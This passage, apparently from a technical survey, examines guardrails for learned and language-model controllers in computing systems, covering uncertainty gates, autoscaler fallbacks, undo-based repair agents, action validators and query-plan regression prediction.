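Coverage is also an average over predictions, even when the data is exchangeable, so it can be lower among the predictions a gate accepts. Suppose coverage is 90% overall, and a gate rejects the 20% of predictions with the widest intervals, all of which contain the true value. Then only 87.5% of the intervals the system relies on contain the true value. A wide interval may still be a useful warning, but only experiments can show how useful it is.

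### An unfamiliar server at Google

In their 2024 study of Google's servers, Gohil and colleagues trained six kinds of model to predict how much memory bandwidth a mix of programs would use. Designers could use such predictions to avoid building servers whose processors wait for memory. The researchers trained the models on 1.2 million samples from four server types. The most accurate model's average error rose from 6.6% to 56% on an unfamiliar server type, code-named Amber, where the other five had errors of 57% to 94%. Both simple and complex models failed because the hardware and the mix of programs differed from those in the training data.

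The researchers then trained a Bayesian network and recorded its uncertainty, the standard deviation of its predictions.

| Server types in the training data | Tested on | Average error | Uncertainty (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | The same four | 8.7% | 1.2 |
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | Amber | 47.7% | 15.6 |
| Quartz, Topaz | The same two | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 |
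| Quartz, Topaz | Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Amber | 56.0% | 15.0 |

The network was about as inaccurate on Amber as the best ordinary models, but its uncertainty was also much higher there. Uncertainty stayed low for Jade and Opal, which were also new but resemble the servers in the training data. Any uncertainty threshold between 3.4 and 15 GB/s would separate Amber from the other servers.

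Still, that gap separates only Amber from the other server types, and uncertainty did not rank the others correctly, since it was higher for Opal than for Jade although Opal's error was lower. The figures are also averages over whole server types, while a gate works on individual predictions. On familiar servers, the Bayesian network had an error of 8.7%, against 6.6% for the best ordinary model, so operators who used it for the warning would get less accurate predictions even when nothing had changed.

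Time was not a problem in this task because the repeated runs took less than a minute, while the fallback was either a detailed simulation that takes hours or a decision by a human designer.

### A resource manager beyond its training range

*Sinan* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned controller that allocates processor capacity among the parts of an online service. Every second, one model predicts the tail latency for each possible allocation, and another predicts the chance of missing the latency target within the next five seconds. The second model is needed because queues take time to build up after a cut in capacity. Of the allocations it predicts will be safe, Sinan chooses the one that uses the least capacity.

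Sinan had guardrails from the start. After a latency violation it had not predicted, it immediately gave every part of the service more capacity. It was also designed to take capacity away more cautiously after repeated errors, but Zhang and colleagues reported that this was never necessary. Sinan always met its latency target in their tests.

Gohil and colleagues rebuilt Sinan on seven machines running a test version of a social network, and added 50 users every two minutes. Violations stayed near zero for the first six minutes, while the number of users was within the training data's range of up to 150. They reached 5% at 200 users and more than 22% at 450. The researchers attribute the increase to requests to read a timeline, which returned more posts and took longer as users were added, so the relationship Sinan had learned between capacity and latency no longer held.

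They then added gates that could reject the model's predictions. The conformal gate used 3,850 calibration examples and rejected a prediction if its interval was wider than 15% of the predicted latency. The distance gate used the internal representation that Sinan's network computes for each input. The Bayesian gate required replacing the model. When a gate rejected a prediction, a rule called AutoScaleOpt made that decision instead. AutoScaleOpt follows Amazon's advice and adds capacity once processor utilization reaches 60%. It ran alongside the model, so switching to it added no delay.

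The table includes figures for processor use from the talk that Gohil and colleagues gave on the paper.

| Controller | Violations compared with plain Sinan | Processor capacity compared with plain Sinan |
|---|---|---|
| Sinan with distance gate | Fewer | Similar |
| Sinan with conformal gate | 2–11% fewer | Lower |
| Bayesian network with gate | 4–16% fewer | Lower |
| Conservative autoscaler, no model | Fewest of all | Far more, with up to threefold overallocation |

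The reductions appear to be in percentage points. If so, the largest ones lower a 22% violation rate to 11% with the conformal gate and 6% with the Bayesian one. At those rates, a service that is allowed to miss its target 0.1% of the time would use up a 30-day error budget in about 3 hours with plain Sinan, 6.5 hours with the conformal gate and 12 hours with the Bayesian one. The gates give engineers more time to respond, but they do not make the unfamiliar load safe.

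The researchers prefer the conformal gate when a model is already in use, because it works with any model and needs only kilobytes of memory. The Bayesian network used 760 MB and almost a whole processor, which is acceptable for one central controller but would be too much on every server.

The choice of fallback may have limited the results as much as the choice of gate. In the 2021 tests, AutoScaleOpt on its own met the social network's latency target 76.3% of the time with 200 users and 8.7% with 350. The conservative autoscaler met it at every load. It starts adding capacity at 30% utilization and, in 2021 as well, needed up to three times as much capacity as Sinan. But a fallback runs only when the gate rejects a prediction. If the fallback handled a tenth of decisions and used three times Sinan's capacity for each, average use would rise by only 20%. Gohil and colleagues did not test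 the gate with the conservative autoscaler as its fallback.

They also did not compare their gates with one that overrides the same share of predictions at random, so some of the improvement could come from using the autoscaler more often rather than from choosing the right predictions to override. Lower thresholds reduced violations but also made the system fall back more often, which fits either explanation.

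A 15% threshold may also accept or reject the wrong predictions when the goal is to keep latency under a limit. With a limit of 250 ms, the gate rejects a prediction of 30 ms with an interval from 20 to 40 ms because the interval is 67% as wide as the prediction, even though the whole interval is far below the limit. It accepts a prediction of 240 ms with an interval from 225 to 255 ms because the interval is only 12.5% as wide as the prediction, although the true latency could exceed the limit. Comparing the top of the interval with the limit would avoid both mistakes.

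### A cheap model backed by a better one

An uncertain model can also fall back to a better model. In *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues put a decision tree in front of the Bayesian network from the Sinan experiment. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. This one imitates the network and gave the same answer on 94% of the training data. If the tree is uncertain, the system falls back to the network, and if the network is uncertain too, it falls back to AutoScaleOpt.

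The tree takes 0.27 ms per prediction and the network takes 31 ms. That difference matters because the controller has one second to compare many possible divisions of capacity, and the network alone can evaluate only about 32 of them. Depending on load, the tree made 87% to 96% of the decisions. At 87%, the expected time is

$$0.27 + 0.13 \times 31 \approx 4.3 \text{ ms},$$

enough for more than 200 evaluations per second. Violations stayed within half a percentage point of those with the network alone, and processor use was at most 5% higher.

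When Zarkos and colleagues left out the network, so that control passed directly to AutoScaleOpt when the tree was uncertain, violations and processor use both rose. This supports the view that the fallback limits how much a gate can help.

As load rose, the share of decisions in which the system judged the tree uncertain grew from about 4% to 13%. The system still accepted at least 87% of the tree's predictions, even at loads well beyond the training range. The tree may have remained accurate at high load, which would explain the good results. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the gate can detect a failing model.

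### Reads with microseconds to spare

Heimdall is a learned controller for disk reads. Like LinnOS, it predicts which reads will be slow and sends them to a second flash drive with the same data. A read typically takes about 100 microseconds, so the whole decision has to finish within a few microseconds, which leaves almost no time for a check.

Gohil and colleagues concluded that a distance check was the only workable gate. In their tests, it took 7 microseconds per read, while a Bayesian network took 238. Conformal prediction with about 1,000 calibration examples took around 500 microseconds, because the system had to calculate the distance to each example. With about 100 examples it was faster, but it flagged 99.84% of reads as uncertain.

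When the distance gate flagged a read, the system hedged by sending it to both drives, using whichever answer came first and canceling the other request. The test replayed three-minute recordings of traffic from Alibaba, Microsoft and Tencent, intensified to stress the drives.

| Distance measure | Reads flagged | Reduction in average latency | Reduction in p99.9 latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight-line distance) | 5.22% | 12% | 56% |
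| Mahalanobis (adjusted for the spread of the data) | 17.25% | 18% | 57% |

The researchers favor the Euclidean version, since it improves the tail almost as much with less than a third as many duplicate reads.

The gate probably selected reads that were likely to be slow, because the result is better than random selection would suggest. If the gate had picked 5% of reads at random, about 95% of the slowest reads would have had no duplicate, and the p99.9 should barely have changed. However, an uncertainty gate is supposed to select reads that Heimdall has misjudged, and slow reads are not necessarily misjudged.

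### Whether the gate finds the wrong predictions

Bogdan (2026), in *Predicting, Fast and Slow*, trained Heimdall on the first minute of each of 57 recordings and compared its predictions for the next two minutes with the actual speed of every read. Nine uncertainty estimators, including rebuilt versions of the three types used by Gohil and colleagues, scored the uncertainty of each prediction. Bogdan measured each estimator's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

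The medians for the nine estimators ranged from 0.46 to 0.52. In recordings where Heimdall typically misjudged 42% of reads, predictions that the Euclidean gate flagged were wrong only about 4 percentage points more often than those it let through.

The errors had little to do with unfamiliar inputs. Heimdall predicted "slow" for a median of 52% of reads when only 30% were slow, and nearly three quarters of its mistakes were fast reads predicted to be slow. Bogdan traces the bias to the training labels, which mark whole periods as slow even though many reads within them are fast. A model can be consistently and confidently wrong about familiar inputs, so an estimator that measures uncertainty or distance will miss such errors.

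Bogdan's alternative uses the results of earlier reads. A table of 4,096 entries groups reads by four things known in advance: their size, the amount of data already waiting, the age of the oldest waiting request, and whether the drive has just been idle. Each entry $q$ estimates how often such reads are slow. It starts at 0.5, and after each read the system updates it by

$$q \leftarrow q + \frac{x - q}{64},$$

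where $x$ is 1 if the read was slow and 0 if it was fast. If Heimdall predicts "fast" where $q$ is high, or "slow" where $q$ is low, the prediction is suspect. This table reached a median AUROC of 0.68 and beat the best of the nine estimators on 50 of the 57 recordings. A lookup takes 21 nanoseconds, about as long as Bogdan's version of the distance check, so speed alone does not make distance the only option.

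Some features of the test favor the table. The table kept learning from every completed read, while the nine estimators stopped learning after the first minute. Bogdan also scored each method by its worst 30-second window, so an estimator that was slightly helpful overall could still score near 0.5. The test inputs came from the same recordings as the training data, only minutes later, a much smaller shift than moving to the Amber server. Distance could work better when the shift is larger. But Gohil and colleagues used equally short recordings in their experiment, so this is a fair test of the use they proposed.

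Latency also improved less in Bogdan's tests. The better of the two distance measures cut Heimdall's p99.9 by 3% to 24%, compared with the earlier 56%, and Bogdan could not tell whether the drives, the recordings or the training explained the difference. When the system also hedged, meaning that it duplicated any read that went unanswered for unusually long, the method of choosing suspect predictions made little difference. Even perfect knowledge of which predictions had been wrong in an earlier replay lowered the p99.9 by at most 13%. In the logs published with Heimdall, hedging without a model had a lower p99.9 than Heimdall on all six pairs of recordings, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9, though Heimdall had the lower average latency on all six. Lower tail latency is therefore weak evidence that a gate can recognize bad predictions.

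Learning from results has its own limits. Bogdan's table lost to a simple measure of the model's own confidence in one of two other hedging tasks, and only narrowly beat it in the second. Learning from results also depends on quick feedback. A disk read shows whether the prediction was right within microseconds or milliseconds, but an autoscaler's prediction may take minutes to check, and a prediction about a new server design can't be checked until somebody builds the server.

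## Tests on scaling and repairing cloud services

The gates around Sinan judged predictions one at a time. Some other safeguards for autoscalers instead keep the model away from the service while it is still learning, and others let it act but make it more cautious when the service has recently missed its target.

### Letting rules run the service during training

Reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, which can hurt customers on a live service. Qiu, Mao and colleagues measured this harm in *AWARE* (2023) before trying to reduce it. They ran 16 typical cloud workloads on a five-node Kubernetes cluster and let FIRM, an existing learned autoscaler, train from scratch. FIRM sets the number of replicas and how much processor time and memory each one gets. The table compares FIRM with Kubernetes' standard autoscalers on the same traffic. Each training episode consists of 100 scaling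 decisions.

| Training episodes | SLO violations | Processor utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56 times as many as the rules | 32% lower |
| 101–200 | 22 times | 43% lower |
| 201–300 | 13 times | 22% lower |
| 301–400 | 10 times | 10% lower |

The rules had five violations per 100 episodes, so the first row corresponds to about 280. The untrained model also wasted capacity, so it cost more to run while giving customers worse service. It needed about 400 episodes to outperform the rules.

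AWARE's safeguard for this period is called bootstrapping. At first the standard rule-based autoscalers run the service, and none of the model's decisions reach the cluster. The model learns from a record of the conditions the autoscalers encountered, the actions they took and the rewards that followed. A model trained this way can badly overestimate the value of actions missing from the record, so AWARE steers its training toward the recorded ones. Once the average reward reaches a threshold, the model takes over and learns from its own decisions.

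To test this, Qiu and colleagues combined parts of the 16 workloads into 1,000 synthetic applications and ran 100 comparisons on an 11-node cluster. Compared with a learning agent that controlled the service from the start, bootstrapping reduced SLO violations during training by a factor of 16.9 and raised processor utilization by 47.5%. This does not mean that AWARE beat the rules. Over the 400 episodes in the table, the unguarded model averaged about 25 times as many violations as the rules. If that ratio held on the second cluster, AWARE would have had about 1.5 times as many violations as the rules (25 divided by 16.9). The improvement comes mainly from the guardrail, because the model was not in control for much of the training.

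The test for handing over control seems to measure how well the rules are doing, which is little evidence of whether the model is ready. Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at 130, roughly the average reward the rules earn. Their published algorithm compares it with recent recorded rewards, which come from the rules' decisions during bootstrapping. They also report that a higher threshold left the rules in control indefinitely because the measured reward never reached it. Trying the model on a small share of traffic first would be more informative.

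If rewards fall after the handover, AWARE resumes training on the live service by default, but operators of critical services can choose to return to the rules instead. When the researchers changed the size of requests or the pattern of load, a model that retrained had about a third as many violations as one that never did. Because that gain came from updating the model, it isn't evidence for or against the fallback.

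### Uneven traffic with a graded fallback

Autothrottle, mentioned earlier, permanently divides control between a learned model and simple local controllers. The model relates a service's latency to throttling, which happens when the operating system pauses a program that has used up its allowance of processor time. It then sets a throttling target for the controllers. A sudden rise in load increases throttling, so the controllers can adjust the allowance before the model sets a new target. They would also follow a bad target, so the design protects a service better against slow decisions than against wrong ones.

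*Slant* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used Autothrottle as the autoscaler beneath a learned load balancer. A load balancer usually spreads requests evenly, which leaves every replica about half busy and gives the autoscaler no clear reason to add or remove capacity. Slant instead sends most requests to a few replicas. The busy replicas show how much capacity the service needs, and the autoscaler can safely shrink the idle ones.

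This only works if the busy replicas stay below the point where they slow down, which ranged from 60% to 85% utilization in the tests, depending on the service. Slant estimates this point from load tests, past incidents and cautious trials in production, and uses a low estimate to allow for error. It recalculates each replica's share of traffic every five seconds.

A separate fallback controller watches for signs that the estimate was wrong. It compares each replica's p99 latency with a moving average of that replica's own past values, and flags a rise of, for example, 50%. It also watches for a jump in errors and for early signs of exhaustion, such as memory use climbing toward its limit. The response depends on how serious the problem is:

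- If one replica is slow, Slant sends it less traffic, and gradually restores its share if it recovers within about 30 seconds.
- If that fails or several replicas are in trouble, Slant spreads requests evenly until the measurements settle.
- In an emergency, it limits incoming traffic, asks the autoscaler for more capacity at once and alerts the operators.

Afterward, Slant lowers its estimate of the safe level and runs more cautiously for a while.

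Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a 20-node cluster running a social-network application made of 28 services. The application ran at 60% of the load it could sustain, with an SLO of 200 ms p99 latency.

| Version | p99 | Processor cores | Requests over 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even distribution, no Slant | 156 ms | 115.0 | 0.15% |
| Complete Slant | 128 ms | 81.5 | 0.02% |
| Without uneven traffic | 142 ms | 110.0 | 0.08% |
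| Without learned safe levels | 138 ms | 96.0 | 0.12% |
| Considering only the processor | 135 ms | 82.5 | 0.15% |
| Without the fallback controller | 131 ms | 81.5 | 0.18% |

This experiment separates the effects of uneven traffic and the fallback more clearly than most. Uneven traffic accounts for most of the saved cores, and the fallback saves none. But removing the fallback multiplied slow requests by nine, to slightly more than with even distribution and no Slant. Every version met the p99 target of 200 ms, but Slant without its fallback would have missed a stricter target of 99.9% of requests within 200 ms. Removing the fallback raised the p99 by only 3 ms, so an engineer watching that figure would hardly have noticed the difference.

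The benefit depends on how often something went wrong during the tests, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the fallback acted or how often it acted needlessly. In other tests, they deliberately broke parts of the system. Slant recovered from the loss of a replica in 8 seconds, compared with 14 for even distribution. When a database became twice as slow, latency rose to 1.8 times its normal level with Slant and 2.6 times with even distribution. Those tests compare all of Slant with an ordinary load balancer, so how much the fallback contributed is unknown. The idle replicas probably account for most of the faster recovery, since they had room for the lost replica's traffic.

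The fallback could cause trouble in two ways. First, it checks latency against a moving average, which also rises when latency grows gradually. If the average mostly reflects the last five minutes and p99 latency grows by 5% a minute, latency doubles in about 14 minutes but stays within about 25% of the average, so the check would not react. A fixed limit, such as the SLO's 200 ms, would catch the increase. Second, the autoscaler may have shrunk the idle replicas by the time Slant returns to even distribution, so an equal share of traffic could overload them until the autoscaler enlarges them again.

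### Spending the error budget on purpose

Slant's fallback reacts to problems in the last few minutes. BACC, the autoscaler that treats the error budget as a constraint, also considers how the service has performed since the budget period began. As a safeguard, it adds a margin to its forecast and increases that margin as the budget runs down, but it has no second policy to switch to.

Every five minutes, BACC forecasts the peak number of requests per minute over the next few minutes, then corrects the forecast using its recent errors. Suppose it has recorded the ratio of actual to forecast peak for 19 earlier periods. Its risk tolerance is the allowed chance that the next peak will exceed the corrected forecast. At a tolerance of 5%, the conformal rule described earlier picks the largest of the 19 ratios, say 1.6. At 30%, it picks the fourteenth smallest, say 1.1. If the original forecast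 is 10,000 requests a minute, multiplying by these ratios gives corrected forecasts of 16,000 and 11,000. If each replica can safely handle 1,200 requests a minute, BACC orders 14 replicas at the 5% tolerance and 10 at the 30% tolerance.

BACC then adjusts the tolerance based on the service's past SLO violations. It compares the rate the SLO allows with the violation rate over the past day or the whole period, whichever is higher. If the violation rate is above the limit, BACC lowers the tolerance by the full difference at each decision, but if the rate is below the limit, it raises the tolerance by only a fifth of the difference.

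A second calculation protects what is left of the budget. If the remaining requests can afford a violation rate of $u$, the forecast may be too low for at most a share

$$p_{\max} = \frac{u - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

of them, where $p_0$ is the violation rate when the forecast is high enough and $p_1$ the rate when it is too low. For example, suppose a service may miss its target for 5% of requests and has missed it for 7% halfway through the period. With steady traffic, it can afford 3% in the second half. If 1% of requests are slow under a good forecast and 21% under a bad one, the forecast may fall short for only a tenth of the requests. BACC lowers its risk tolerance accordingly. Between the regular decisions, a trigger can add replicas if load exceeds the plan and violations are running too high, but it cannot remove any.

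*BACC* reports simulations covering all 20 combinations of five traffic recordings from Microsoft's Azure cloud, two types of SLO and two targets. The table shows the results for the hardest recording, which was very bursty, when 95% of requests had to finish within 500 ms. The Kubernetes rule appears twice, once with the settings its testers chose for the 95% target and once with those they chose for a stricter 99% target.

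| Controller | Slow or failed requests (limit 5%) | Average replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 18.5% | 3.4 |
| Forecast with a fixed risk tolerance | 1.4% | 7.7 |
| Risk tolerance adjusted to the budget | 3.7% | 7.7 |
| Complete BACC, with the trigger | 4.0% | 6.8 |
| Kubernetes rule, set for 95% | 10.0% | 4.3 |
| Kubernetes rule, set for 99% | 3.1% | 7.4 |

The forecast alone broke the SLO in ten of the 20 combinations. The fixed tolerance broke it in none but left at least 42% of the budget unused. Adjusting the tolerance saved up to 35% of the replicas without breaking any SLO. All 20 combinations also stayed within their limits when Chronos-2, a large pretrained model from Amazon, replaced the forecasting method. In these tests, then, the safeguards around the forecast kept the services within their SLOs, and changing the forecast mainly changed the number of replicas.

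BACC's main advantage over the Kubernetes rule seems to be that it finds a suitable margin for each workload without an engineer having to tune it. The rule met 16 of the 20 targets and failed only on the bursty recording. The researchers had used two earlier days of traffic to choose one setting for all five recordings, for each type of SLO and target. The last row of the table shows that the stricter setting would also have met the 95% target on the bursty recording, with only 0.6 more replicas than BACC, but it used about twice as many replicas as BACC on the other four recordings.

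Another test replayed a day of traffic on a real Kubernetes system running on one large machine. On the regular recording, BACC and the Kubernetes rule both met the SLO in all three runs, and BACC needed 17% fewer replicas. On the bursty recording, BACC averaged 7.5 replicas and met the SLO in all three runs, while the Kubernetes rule averaged 5.0 and missed it in all three.

In those replays, BACC used 76% of the permitted failures on the regular recording and 87% on the bursty one. Operators may not want an autoscaler to use so much of this budget, because other failures count against it too. BACC would detect violations caused by a faulty software release, but it can only respond by adding replicas, which does not repair the release. An operator could reserve part of the budget by giving BACC a lower limit than the SLO allows.

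### Repairs that must not make things worse

Limits on a scaler are easy to write because it chooses a number. Repairs are harder to limit because they can be almost any sequence of commands. Researchers now use language models to propose repairs. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate language-model agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults without a person. Since nobody can list all the bad repairs in advance, STRATUS checks the result of each one and undoes it if the service is worse off.

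The rule depends on a severity score,

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights $w$ are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS keeps the changes only if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise another agent restores the recorded state. In one of the researchers' examples, moving programs off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the repair stands. In another, installing a faulty software version raises it from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the change.

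A short proof shows that if every undo works exactly and only one agent changes the system at a time, severity is never above its starting level once a repair has finished or been undone. The guarantee does not apply during a repair. In the second example, customers experience a severity of 30 until the undo is complete. The limit of 20 commands shortens that period but does not cap the damage.

The score can also mislead. If the score weights its components equally, a repair that clears three alerts but breaks two more service commitments lowers severity by one, so STRATUS would keep it. A repair that changes nothing would also pass. If load falls while an agent is working, a harmful change may look like an improvement.

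The hardest assumption to meet is that actions can be undone exactly. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Kubernetes makes undo easier because it works from a written description of the desired state, and restoring an earlier description usually brings back the old state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not undo everything, such as changes to data inside an application or messages already sent to outside systems.

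STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents did on two sets of tests. The researchers credit its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again, which suggests that a guardrail can make an agent more capable as well as safer. However, they did not compare it with fixed repair rules, and the models they used (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3) are now well behind the best. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, notes that evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

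### A short list of permitted actions

The system in *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies most of its safeguards before it takes an action. It gives a planner a summary of the slow requests, recent software changes and the machines involved. The planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, must choose one of four actions: add one replica, add a tenth of a processor core, remove one replica from its machine so that it restarts elsewhere, or return to an earlier software version.

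A validator then checks the form of the answer, its size and whether operators have excluded the target. Further checks use the current state of the cluster, for example to determine whether removing a replica would leave too few running. Another check stops a language model from adding capacity to the front end when measurements show that the delay arises in a service behind it. A person has to approve each plan, although in the experiments a script approved every plan that passed the checks.

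After ARBITER adds a replica or processor time, it monitors whether the replicas still report that they are ready, and reverses the change if they do not. This check would miss many latency problems, because a slow replica can still report that it is ready. The other two actions have no automatic reversal.

The validator allowed 77 of 78 recorded answers from language models and denied one that asked for three extra replicas. It also rejected all 11 bad inputs that the researchers wrote to test it, including a request for 99 replicas and a command to delete a whole group of services. These were easy to catch because each broke a rule about form, type or size. An answer that is permitted but useless is harder to stop. In one recorded case, another program on the same machine was slowing the service, and an early version of the instructions did not explain the option of moving the replica.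 All three models chose something else until the researchers added the explanation. Since the validator denied only one of all the recorded answers, it must have allowed most of those choices.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia do not measure how often ARBITER's limits block an action that would have helped. This is hard to judge even for the one denial, because a service badly short of capacity might need three replicas. The limits would require three separate plans to add them.

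They compare the planners using a social-network application on a four-node cluster. The language models only answered recorded cases in the first, second and fourth rows of the table, but in the third row a language model worked on the live system.

| Fault | Kubernetes autoscaler | ARBITER with fixed rules | ARBITER with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software version wastes processor time | Ran five copies of the faulty version | Restored the old version in 5 of 5 runs | Same answer as the rules in every case |
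| New version adds delay only | Did nothing | Restored the old version in 5 of 5 runs | Same answer as the rules in every case |
| Overload behind the front end | Never acted on the overloaded service; p99 3.1 s | Chose the right service in 5 of 5 runs; p99 2.4 s | Chose the right service in 5 of 5 runs; p99 4.4 s |
| Busy program on the same machine | Could only add replicas | Chose more processor time | Chose to move the replica |

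The first two rows are evidence for a broader set of actions, but not for using language models, because fixed rules were enough. The rules restored the old version about 80 seconds after the fault began. In the third row, the language model picked the right service, but latency was still worse than with the autoscaler that never touched that service. The researchers suggest that waiting for the model's answer slowed the requests. In recorded cases the answer took only about four seconds, so with five runs each, chance or some other difference may also have contributed.

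The models chose better than the rules only in the last row. There they used a list of neighboring programs that the researchers had added to the recorded case by hand and that the rules did not read. An engineer who knew about this fault could write a rule for it, so the models' advantage is in faults that nobody has written a rule for yet, and only this one case supports it. In separate live tests with a busy neighbor, ARBITER's rules successfully moved the replica in all five runs, but this did not make the service faster. The median p99 latency was 112 seconds, compared with 103 seconds with the autoscaler alone.

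None of the tests ran a language model without the validator, so they cannot show how much harm it prevented.

### Models that redirect traffic every ten seconds

Over a longer series of decisions, small models did cause harm that the guardrails failed to stop. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) tests 15 openly available language models as controllers of HAProxy, a widely used load balancer, over 224 ten-minute runs. The test fleets had three to nine servers, and every third server returned an error for 5% of its requests. Every ten seconds, the model read the error counts and could change a server's share of traffic, take it out of service or bring it back.

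Fixed rules limited each plan to three actions at a time and only one removal, and capped each change in a server's traffic weight at 50 points on a scale of 100. These rules changed 194 of nearly 12,000 plans, or 1.6%. Of those, 120 would have changed a weight by too much, and 62 would have removed several servers at once.

Many of the blocked removals were probably correct. They came mostly from the Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on, and three of the four Qwen3 models never removed a healthy server. In a fleet with three faulty servers, removing all three at once would have been right. The limit delayed this by at least 20 seconds, which is fairly short compared with the four to five minutes the models typically took to find all three.

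The same limit did not prevent the worst outcome. With three servers, one small model caused errors on about 13% of requests, nearly eight times as many as leaving HAProxy alone. Faulty servers failed only 5% of their requests, so even sending all traffic to one of them could not have produced that rate. The model probably took every server out of service at times, which it could do within half a minute by removing them one at a time. Requiring a minimum number of servers in service would have prevented this, like the floor in the earlier autoscaler example, whereas the rate limit only delayed it.

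Most models with at least about 3 billion active parameters (those used to produce each word) did much better, reducing errors by a median of about 88%. Without a controller, 1.4% to 2.0% of requests failed, so about 0.2% still failed with one. That is twice what a 99.9% target allows, partly because the ten-minute runs include the time the models took to find the faulty servers. The p99 latency was 49 ms in the runs with larger models, compared with 18 ms when nobody intervened, because fewer servers had to handle the same traffic. The service might therefore have missed an SLO for latency even as errors fell, and none of the guardrails checked latency.

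The models also often reversed correct decisions. In 149 runs, the model at some point removed exactly the faulty servers, but 83 of those runs ended with a different set of servers removed. The instructions were to restore a server's traffic gradually once its error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. A server that receives no requests produces no errors, so it soon looks healthy. Hysteresis is meant to solve this problem, but here it existed only as advice to the model. A fixed rule could have kept a removed server out for a minimum time, then tested it with a small amount of traffic.

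One model, GPT-OSS, performed worse when it reasoned for longer. At its highest reasoning setting, it took about 18 seconds per decision instead of the planned ten and completed fewer than half of the 60 decisions. Its median reduction in errors fell from 88% to 74%. SOL's action loop, described earlier, would have stopped waiting and taken a safe action.

Chauhan and Pendyala call the guardrails a safety floor that makes unstable models usable. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because every run had the guardrails on. They also compared the language models only with a load balancer that ignored errors, whereas an operator would most want a comparison with a simple error-based rule. Healthy servers in the test never returned errors, so a few lines of code could have removed any server with a steady error rate, as long as enough others remained.

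## Databases: checking changes before and after they apply

Comparing a learned controller with the policy it replaced is easier in a database than in an autoscaler, because the same query often runs many times before and after a change. Engineers can also run a query with and without the change on the same data. Researchers can therefore count regressions query by query, and two kinds of guardrail depend on such counts. One tests a change before customers depend on it, and the other applies the change, measures the result and reverses the change if queries slow down.

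### Query plans and indexes

A query specifies which data to retrieve but not how to find it. Suppose a shop's software requests all orders from customers in Oslo. The database could read every order and check where the customer lives, or find the Oslo customers first and then look up each one's orders. A query plan is one such sequence of steps. The query optimizer, the part of the database that chooses the plan, estimates how many rows each step will produce, uses those estimates to predict how much work each plan will take, and picks the plan with the least predicted work among those it considers.

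An index is a sorted copy of one or more columns, with pointers to the full rows. An index on the customer number lets the database find one customer's orders without reading the whole table. But the database has to update the index whenever a program adds an order, so an index that speeds up some queries can slow down others.

Wrong row estimates are a common cause of bad query plans. Suppose looking up one customer's orders through an index takes 0.1 ms and reading the whole orders table takes 2 seconds. If the optimizer estimates that there are 50 customers in Oslo, it will choose the index lookups, which should take 5 ms. If there are actually 100,000, the lookups take 10 seconds, five times as long as reading the table.

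A trained model can replace the optimizer's row estimates or cost formula, steer it toward a different plan, or help choose which indexes to build. *PerfGuard* (Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues) reports that Microsoft saw regressions with learned row estimates, learned costs and a learned steering method on SCOPE, its system for processing very large datasets. This was partly because the models affected one another. A learned cost model may behave differently once another model supplies its row estimates, even if both did well when tested separately.

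### Predicting which jobs will slow down

SCOPE ran hundreds of thousands of jobs a day. Before each release of the optimizer, engineers re-ran a sample of these jobs in a test environment with both the old and new versions. This took tens of thousands of test runs and left hundreds of regressions to investigate by hand. The sample still did not represent the whole workload.

PerfGuard, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2021, was meant to reduce this work by predicting regressions from the plans alone. Producing a plan costs very little compared with running it, so the system can produce two plans for every job, one with the learned feature and one without. A neural network then compares them and predicts

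$$\Delta = \frac{c - c'}{c + c'},$$

where $c$ is the cost of running the old plan and $c'$ the cost of running the new one. A job whose cost falls from 150 to 100 scores 0.2, and one whose cost rises from 100 to 150 scores −0.2. Predicting this difference is easier than predicting either cost. If the new plan leaves out an expensive step that moves data between machines, it is probably faster, whatever the total.

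The researchers used 4,000 jobs that had run both with and without learned row estimates, training on 80% of them and testing on the rest. The best model predicted the direction of the change correctly for 58% of jobs, compared with about half for guessing. An operator who relied on it alone would have let through 31% of the regressions and rejected 51% of the improvements. Some of these errors hardly matter, because about 15% of the test jobs had a $\Delta$ within 0.01 of zero. Comparing the optimizer's own cost estimates was much less useful, because most of them predicted an improvement.

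On Spark, another data-processing system, PerfGuard caught 21 of 30 regressions in a standard set of queries. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 85%.

These predictions are too weak to replace test runs, but they can help decide which jobs to test. Ammerlaan and colleagues suggest testing 60% of jobs as a starting point. In their experiment, this saved 30% of the testing cost, with a false-positive rate of about 5% (false positives were jobs predicted to improve that slowed down). They also calculated a range around each prediction from a second model. About 85% of the ranges contained the true value, but they were typically around 0.25 wide. Since most jobs changed by much less than that, the range often included both an improvement and a regression.

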